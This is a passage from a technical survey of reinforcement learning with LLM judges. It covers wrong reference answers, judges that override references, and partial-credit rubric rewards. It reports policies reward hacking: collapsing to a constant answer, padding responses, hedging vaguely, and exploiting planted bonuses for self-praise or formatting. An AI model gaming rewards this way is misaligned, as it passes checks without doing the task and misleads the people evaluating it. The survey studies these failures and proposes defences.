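Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with correct and wrong references, and γ measures how much learning carries over between problems. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the threshold is one third. This is consistent with the result at 90% active errors, where the repaired policy scored 25.1, about the same as the untrained one.

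The majority answer is most likely to be wrong on hard problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, it was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH-500 but 73% of those in AIME 2024. The correct answer may be among the samples and still lose the vote, as *TRUER* (2026) found with groups of 32. A wrong reference can also become the majority answer if training keeps rewarding it, and then there is no disagreement left to detect. If the facts have changed since the policy's pre-training, a stable majority may replace an up-to-date reference with an old answer.

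Rewarding the majority answer can reinforce the majority's errors. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run that used no references and rewarded only agreement with the majority. The policy ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem, and its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Yang and colleagues' conditions make this less likely, as do stricter ones. *DE-Venus* (2026), a later implementation, replaces a reference only if the new answer passes fixed reliability thresholds and also outperforms the current reference by a set margin.

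None of these experiments used free-text answers. A judge would have to group such answers by meaning before it could find a majority, and grouping eight answers takes up to 28 comparisons. The judge's mistakes would then affect the references as well as the rewards.

### How much wrong references matter

Earlier work had suggested that wrong references hardly matter. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a maths dataset in which every reference was a supposedly wrong answer, one that the same model had given and a checker had rejected. Its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of the accuracy it reached when trained on correct references.

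Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these "wrong" references and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset stored only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang then filtered the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong reference with the list, and GPT-5 looked for matches that Math-Verify had missed. This removed 16.4% of the problems. They checked 100 of GPT-5's final decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

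After training on the 12,769 problems that remained, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct references, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another maths competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so any gains probably came from learning the format. When trained with random integers as references, it scored below the untrained model.

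The wrong references in this experiment were highly active because they were the policy's own mistakes. The policy's average reward was 149% higher than with correct references, since it was easier for the policy to repeat its mistakes than to solve the problems. The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

Zhu and Kang also trained with five variants of GRPO on data in which 50% of the references were wrong. One variant, PGFC, corrects the reward for a known error rate, which they set to the true rate. None of the five beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct references. PGFC assumes that errors are random, but the errors in this data depended on the question. Zhu and Kang did not test Yang and colleagues' method, which changes the references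 instead of the update.

Real errors in reference answers did similar damage. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected version of the 600 BIRD items. Models trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher. Ye and colleagues ran a similar comparison on medical scores, and training on recomputed references gave a 13.5-point advantage on physician-labelled cases. Both teams tested on corrected answers, which is essential because a test that used the same faulty references would give the policy credit for reproducing their errors.

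Some later results differ. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced references with the policy's most frequent wrong answer and saw little loss in performance with up to 30% wrong references. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on maths and science, but Llama models on maths and Qwen models on graph problems did worse at 50% and above. Llama's training reward rose about as fast with wrong references as with correct ones, which suggests the model was memorising the wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training, because Qwen had seen much more maths than Llama.

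The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small loss and partly about the type of error. Zhu and Kang lost 1.5 points at 10%, which another researcher might reasonably consider tolerable. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studied rewards reversed at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run. Unlike random reversals, an active wrong reference rewards the same wrong answer every time.

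The choice of model and benchmark also made wrong references look harmless. Gupta and Joshi report that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, and Llama gained little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from memory when given the first 60% of each, so its score on that benchmark is weak evidence of what it learned from the rewards. Zhu and Kang used the same model for their maths runs, but they also tested it on newer competitions and found the same pattern with other models on BIRD. The evidence therefore favours treating wrong references as a serious problem when the policy can reproduce them.

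Zhu and Kang's maths rewards came from Math-Verify, so their results apply most directly to a judge that follows the reference. Such a judge would reward the same wrong answers and still reject valid answers missing from the reference, an issue that affected 9.0% of the original problems. A judge that ignores the reference when its own answer differs could do better or worse.

### Judges that ignore the reference

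*Judging Against the Reference* tested how often judges do this. The researchers took questions from four factual datasets and replaced each reference with a wrong one. In a random swap, they used an answer of the same type from a different question, such as another person's name. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. They also produced two one-sentence answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped one. Each judge used the SimpleQA grading prompt to grade both answers against both references.

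A judge that follows its instructions should accept whichever answer matches the reference it sees. All 13 judges were less accurate after random swaps, and the largest drops were mostly on SciQ, a set of science questions. GPT-4o's accuracy there fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Larger models were not consistently better within a family.

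When the reference is wrong, the answers the judge accepts matter for training. The next table gives the acceptance rates on SciQ for the true answer and for the false answer that matches the swapped reference.

| Judge | Random swap, true answer | Random swap, false answer | Plausible swap, true answer | Plausible swap, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% | 6.3% | 60.5% |
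| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9% | 30.3% | 36.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% | 59.2% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 76.0% | 92.7% | 22.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% | 3.6% | 99.8% |

After a random swap, GPT-4o usually rejected both the true answer and the false one, so training on that prompt would be mostly wasted, much as it is with an inactive wrong reference. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B accepted the true answer more often, so a policy could still learn it. GPT-5 followed the reference almost every time and would have reinforced the false answer.

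When a plausible false answer replaced the correct reference, all five judges accepted the false answer more often than the true one. Real reference errors are usually plausible too, so a developer cannot rely on the judge to correct them.

The judges failed because they relied on their own knowledge. When the researchers chose a swapped reference that matched the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy barely dropped. Accuracy also fell less for facts that change quickly, probably because the judges had no firm answer to these questions. Judges are therefore more likely to follow the reference on these topics, which helps when the reference is newer than their knowledge but hurts when it is out of date.

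Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by 48.7 points after random swaps. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the drop to 34.1 points. With worked examples, the drop was 49.2 points, and when the judge reasoned first, it was 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all of them GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge. In one, the question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer were "Bing Russell". GPT-4o identified the right answer as Shere Khan and marked the response incorrect. After plausible swaps, however, reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

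### When overriding the reference helps

An obedient judge grades responses against the reference, while an overriding judge grades them against its own answer to the question. The table compares their verdicts in four cases. The last column assumes the judge's own answer is wrong and differs from the reference.

| Reference | Policy's answer | Obedient judge | Overriding judge, own answer right | Overriding judge, own answer wrong |
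|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True, so it matches the reference | Rewards | Rewards | Rejects |
| Right | False, and the same as the overriding judge's mistake | Rejects | – | Rewards |
| Wrong | False, and matches the reference | Rewards | Rejects | Rejects |
| Wrong | True | Rejects | Rewards | Rejects |

Letting the judge override the reference answer prevents grading errors when the reference is wrong and the judge knows the correct answer, but it causes them when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes the harmful case in a method where the judge answers the question first and uses its own answer as a reference. When the judge is confidently wrong, it rejects correct responses.

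Suppose a share e of the references is wrong, the judge's own answer is wrong on a share b of the questions, and the two kinds of error are independent. Overriding replaces a wrong reference with a right answer on e(1 − b) of the questions and a right reference with a wrong answer on (1 − e)b. It comes out ahead if

e(1 − b) > (1 − e)b, which simplifies to e > b

The judge should override the reference answer only if the judge is wrong less often than the references are. If 27% of the references are wrong and the judge is wrong on 10% of questions, the judge is right in about 77% of the cases where exactly one of the two is wrong. If 5% of the references are wrong and the judge is wrong on 20% of questions, that share falls to about 17%.

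This comparison counts errors, but whether the policy can reproduce them also matters. A judge from the same model family as the policy may be wrong about the same things. If that judge can override the reference, it would reward mistakes the policy already makes, much like the wrong references in Zhu and Kang's experiment.

Overriding the reference does less harm when the question is ambiguous and the answer is valid on another reading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference gave the actress who played the girl in the 2003 film. The judge accepted an answer about the unnamed characters in the story, which is at least as natural a reading.

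A judge can also go wrong by following the reference too closely when other answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges that look for factual errors in summaries. A judge given neither the original article nor a reference summary scored 0.565. With only the reference summary, the score was slightly lower, at 0.552, because the judge marked correct sentences as errors when they were missing from the reference. On questions with one correct answer, however, a reference raised the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919.

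### Repairs and their costs

The most thorough way to fix reference answers is to have experts solve the questions again. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), experts in machine learning and finance spent about 24 minutes solving each problem and inspecting its reference answer. At that rate, 600 problems would take 240 hours, and a training set of 10,000 would take 4,000 hours.

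Ye and colleagues reduced this work by having a model do most of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and a tool for running code, computed each medical score five times without seeing the original reference. The researchers kept a new reference if at least four of the five runs agreed. Three physicians then worked out the scores themselves for 50 of the cases where the old and new references differed most. The new references agreed with the physicians 74% of the time and the old ones 20%. Because the researchers selected cases with large differences, neither figure estimates accuracy over the whole dataset. The new references that disagreed with the physicians show that repeated runs of one model can agree on a wrong answer.

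When a question has several acceptable answers, storing all of them fixes a reference that lists only one, and it can also reduce the number of judge calls. The search system in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first checks for an exact match with any listed answer and calls a judge only if it finds none. But someone has to find and check the additional answers, and any false one becomes another wrong reference. If the question is ambiguous, it is usually better to rewrite it, since listing answers to different readings would reward a policy for answering a reading that wasn't intended.

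Checking only suspicious questions takes less work than checking every question. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference may be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, supports this. On questions with a faulty problem or answer, correction raised the scores of eight leading models by 30 to 40 points, so the models' correct answers had often been marked wrong.

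Most flags can still be false alarms. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, used results from a trial run to flag 462 questions, and experts found that 112 needed correction. At 24 minutes each, checking the flagged questions would take about 185 hours, compared with 1,400 hours for all of the roughly 3,500 questions in the benchmark. The paper did not measure how many faulty questions the flags missed. Errors that the models share with the reference would not raise a flag.

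Experts can also supply correct references where the policy's own majority answer is least reliable. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtain correct references for a small set of selected questions and use the model's own answers for the rest. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which correct references for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

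A developer without access to experts can drop the flagged questions. For *IslamicTurathBench*, this would discard 350 sound questions along with the 112 faulty ones. That loss may be acceptable in a large training set, but the discarded questions will include some of the hardest, on which strong models agree because they make the same mistake.

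## What partial credit changes

An answer may match only part of the reference solution. With a binary reward, it gets either full credit or none, while partial credit allows rewards in between. This lets the policy learn from questions it cannot yet answer fully, but it also creates ways to earn reward without answering them.

### Grades, sub-questions and rubrics

The simplest kind of partial credit is a numeric grade. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a judge that compares the response with the reference and grades the response from 1 to 10, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, lets the judge give any score from 0 to 1 because many of its answers are lists or descriptions that an agent may get partly right. Su and colleagues used the judge's confidence in its verdict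 as a reward. That value also lies between 0 and 1, but it measures how sure the judge is, not how much of the answer is right.

*StructVRM* gives partial credit by splitting a question into sub-questions. Its judge marks each one 0 or 1 against the reference, and the reward is the average mark. A response that solves three of four sub-questions receives 0.75.

A rubric splits the answer into separate points. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using the reference answer as a guide, and label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge then checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is

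r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A response earns the points for a pitfall by avoiding it.

One of their questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The reference answer is one sentence saying that it dissolves better in ethanol. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria is about that conclusion. The others cover matters such as the polarity of the solvents and the role of solubility constants. With the weights above, a response that stated only the reference answer and avoided the pitfall would earn 1.9 of 5.3 points, or 0.36. A response that named the wrong solvent but met the other six criteria would earn 0.81. A real response with the wrong conclusion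 would probably lose some of the other points too, but the formula doesn't require this.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the fixed weights. They used this method to test whether the rubric's author needs a reference. The scores below are for a Qwen2.5-7B policy on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades responses with rubrics written by physicians.

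| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response only | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |

Rubrics written without references led to a policy that scored 3.9 points lower than rubrics written with them, and almost no better than a plain grade against the reference. Using a better model to write the rubrics closed part of this gap, with a score of 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote them without references. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the study's main evaluations, so a policy that had learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly would have scored well in both training and evaluation.

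### Learning from answers that are partly right

Developers want partial credit mainly because a binary reward provides no signal when no answer in the group is fully right. Suppose a question has four parts and the policy gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Only one answer in 16 is fully right, so about 60% of groups of eight have none and provide no signal. If each part earns a quarter of the marks, fewer than one group in 2,000 has eight equal scores and therefore no signal.

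*StructVRM*'s results are consistent with this benefit. Its judge agreed with human experts on 96.83% of a held-out set. On its developers' own benchmark of science and maths questions, the full system scored 79.23, compared with 76.66 without this judge and 75.47 without any reinforcement learning. Adding the judge raised scores in each subject by 1.3 to 3.1 points on questions with several parts, but by at most 1.1 on multiple-choice questions. The judge also recognises correct answers in other wordings, which rules often miss, so a fairer test of partial credit would compare it with the same judge using a binary reward.

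Partial credit can also delay a policy from learning to give complete answers. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified policy in which training strengthens each output at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (here, its reward minus the average reward). Suppose 30% of answers are half right and score 0.5, 1% are fully right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average reward is 0.16, so training strengthens the half-right answers at a rate of 0.30 × 0.34 ≈ 0.10 and the complete ones at 0.01 × 0.84 ≈ 0.008. The half-right answers can therefore crowd out the complete ones before the policy learns to prefer complete answers. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if complete answers start out rare enough.

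They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts that each had two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with the binary reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed to with the binary reward. Programs can check these constraints, so a judge's mistakes did not cause the policy to learn only the easier one.

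### When a vague answer pays

Partial credit can create or remove an incentive to be vague, as the following example with invented numbers shows. A question asks which drug a patient should take, and the reference answer is "propranolol". The policy's best guess at the drug has a 0.4 probability of being right, a 0.5 probability of being a near miss (a different beta blocker), and a 0.1 probability of being a drug from another class. The policy can also answer "a beta blocker", which names the right class with probability 0.9.

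| Reward | Specific answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the right drug only | 0.40 | 0 |
| Also 0.5 for naming only the right class | 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Also 0.5 for a near miss | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 | 0.45 |

Giving credit for naming only the class, such as "a beta blocker", makes the vague answer more rewarding than the specific one. Giving the same credit for a specific but wrong answer from the right class reverses this, because a specific answer from that class then never earns less than the class name. It would also remove the incentive to answer vaguely that a lenient binary judge creates if it accepts the class name half the time.

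The disadvantage is that the policy now earns reward for naming the wrong drug, which could be worse for the patient than naming only the class. If near misses earn nothing, the credit for the class must be below 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, for the specific answer to have the higher expected reward. That limit falls to 0.11 if the policy's best guess is right only 10% of the time, so a fixed credit that is safe on easy questions can encourage vagueness on hard ones. Consistent with this, Khatore and colleagues found that vague answers gained more often on a continuous scale than on a binary one.

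### Small credits and large updates

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels their scale. If one answer earns 0.1 and the other seven earn 0, the mean is 0.0125 and the sample standard deviation is 0.035, so the advantage is 0.0875/0.035 ≈ 2.5. An answer that earns 1 among seven zeros gets the same advantage, even though its reward is ten times larger. (The 2.65 given earlier for a single success uses the population standard deviation, which divides by eight instead of seven.) On a hard question, a wrong answer that earns a little credit for a relevant remark can therefore move the policy as much as a correct answer would.

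The same division amplifies noise. If eight equally good answers get marks between 0.50 and 0.55 because the judge is slightly inconsistent, GRPO turns these differences into full-sized advantages. *Long-MDR* avoids this by subtracting a mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so a credit of 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of full marks. According to Gupta and Joshi, the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO also omits this division.

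Developers sometimes want to enlarge small differences in score. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, grade tasks such as copying text from an image, where responses with one mistake and with ten can both score above 0.9. They stretch the scores for each criterion across the group of responses before adding up the criteria, so that a criterion with a narrow range still affects the ranking. If every response in the group falls below a threshold on a criterion, they cap the stretched scores at half credit, so that the best of eight failures doesn't get full credit for it.

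### A weak judge and a strong one

A judge grading with a rubric makes many small decisions, and each one can be wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these errors during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three models rejected it.

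With the weak judge, the share of new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits by cause:

- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion, for example by giving a diagnosis when the criterion required a diagnosis and a reason.
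- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something that the response only implied or left out.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, most often by accepting a response that was merely on the right topic.

These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many such errors. The half-met criteria and loose matches are smaller versions of near matches.

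The share of new credit that is wrong can rise even when the policy isn't getting worse, because it also rises when the policy runs out of genuine improvements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. Still, quality seems to have declined in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, where the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of the run.

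Problems remained even with the strong judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they compared responses using the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they compared them without the rubrics. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

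The rubrics help to explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A more accurate judge applies such a rubric better but cannot penalise faults that the rubric doesn't cover. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

### Adding up points

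*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that much of the problem comes from adding up the scores for each criterion. A response can then make up for missing the most important point by getting several easy ones.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's own detailed rubric. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Training with summed criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but it lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 and made answers four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Two judges that were not given a rubric also preferred the untrained model's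 medical answers.

The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and graded them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then varied one part of the reward at a time. All the policies in the table started from the same model.

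| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
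| Rewritten groups, with graded marks for each | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria in a single rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

A response earns the points for an all-or-nothing group only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, one easy and two hard, and the policy meets each hard one independently 20% of the time. If the criteria were scored separately and summed, meeting the easy one would always earn a third of the points. With grouping, a response that meets the easy criterion earns all the points in the 4% of cases where it also meets both hard ones, and nothing otherwise. A failure clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for the whole group.

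Shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference, but every alternative to a plain sum of the criteria helped. Graded marks for each group of criteria worked about as well as all-or-nothing marks, so the harm came from rewarding each small point separately, not from partial credit itself. But when all the criteria were put into one group, about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers received identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them.

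None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The best design still adds up its groups' scores, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Simple fine-tuning on example responses from the same rubric dataset reached 66.3. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and some of the rest may come from important faults that the rubrics omit, as Mahmoud and colleagues propose.

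The effect also depended on the subject. With summed criteria, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Credit for form

A judge's preference for a certain style can also act as partial credit, because it adds to the score regardless of content. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated such preferences by adding 0.5 to the rubric score whenever a response contained certain words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with this bonus on two datasets.

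The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. On the instruction-following dataset, exploitation began around step 116 for the words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for the self-praise. The two exceptions were the blessings on that dataset and the format on the medical one, possibly because the policy rarely produced them there. That would fit the earlier finding that exploitation depends on exposure.

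Exploiting the bonus could leave the policy worse than before training. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on the medical data raised the score to 47.4 without a planted preference, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. The experiment shows that a policy learns to exploit a style bonus of this size, but real judges may have weaker preferences.

### Binary and partial credit compared

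The table compares the two kinds of reward. Effects marked "measured" were observed in an experiment, and those marked "inferred" follow from how the reward works.

| Failure | Binary reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Near matches | Measured: training stalled when a checker accepted numbers within 10% | Measured: a weak judge gave credit for half-met criteria. Inferred: near matches can earn credit even from an accurate judge |
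| Hedging | Measured without training: strict judges rejected most vague answers | Measured without training: vague answers beat plain ones more often. Inferred: training would reinforce the ones that do |
| Padding | Inferred: extra material earns nothing once the answer matches | Measured: answers grew fourfold when the judge's points were added up |
| Imitation of form | Measured in one run: headers and made-up context won acceptance | Measured with planted preferences: the policy exploited six of eight |
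| Settling for half an answer | Measured: the policy could learn both of two constraints | Measured: the policy sometimes learned only the easier one |

Only the last row comes from training the same policy with both kinds of reward, and that experiment used rules instead of a judge. The other rows combine studies with different tasks and models, so they show which failures occur but not which reward is worse overall.

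### Designs that limit the harm

One remedy, used by Yu and colleagues, is to label some criteria as essential. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.5 counts as a failure and a score of at least 0.5 but below 1 counts as partly met. The reward is zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, so extra material cannot make up for a wrong answer. In the boric acid example, naming the wrong solvent would earn 0 instead of 0.81. Their full system beat a reward based only on the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks of questions about images. They changed several things at once, so the gain does not measure the effect of essential criteria alone. If every answer in a group fails an essential criterion, the group again provides no signal.

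A veto works the same way for forbidden content. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the answer and the rubric. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria aimed at known exploits and sets the reward to zero if a response violates any of them. A veto needs a reliable judge, since one mistaken verdict removes the reward for a good response.

Another option is to subtract points for false statements. Under ordinary rubric scoring, a wrong statement and a missing one both score 0, so the policy loses nothing by guessing. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion +1 if the response covers it correctly, −1 if it covers it incorrectly and 0 if it leaves it out. Including a statement that is right with probability q then earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. This is negative when q is below 1/2, so the policy scores higher on average by leaving out statements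 that are more likely to be wrong than right.

With the same medical rubrics, this change raised the score on the hardest HealthBench questions from 32.71 to 36.40, though Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once. The penalty does little against vague answers, because the judge's instructions reserve −1 for errors such as fabrications and contradictions, not imprecision alone.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, penalises vagueness directly. Each response may contain some uncertain phrases without penalty, which leaves room for honest doubt, and longer responses are allowed more. Each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it by about 39%.

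A developer can also reserve full marks for a complete match and give little credit for anything less. Suppose a group contains one complete answer, five partial answers and two wrong ones. The table gives their advantages under GRPO, calculated with the population standard deviation.

| Credit for a partial answer | Complete answer | Each partial answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.88 | +0.21 | −1.46 |
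| 0.2 | +2.54 | −0.17 | −0.85 |

With partial credit at 0.5, training reinforces the partial answers along with the complete one, so the policy can learn to give only partial answers. Setting it to 0.2 discourages partial answers when the group contains a complete one. If the group contains none, partial answers still get a positive advantage, so the policy can learn from questions it cannot yet solve. The right value depends on how common partial answers are. In this group, any credit below one third would give them a negative advantage, but if only two of the eight answers were partial, the limit would be one sixth.
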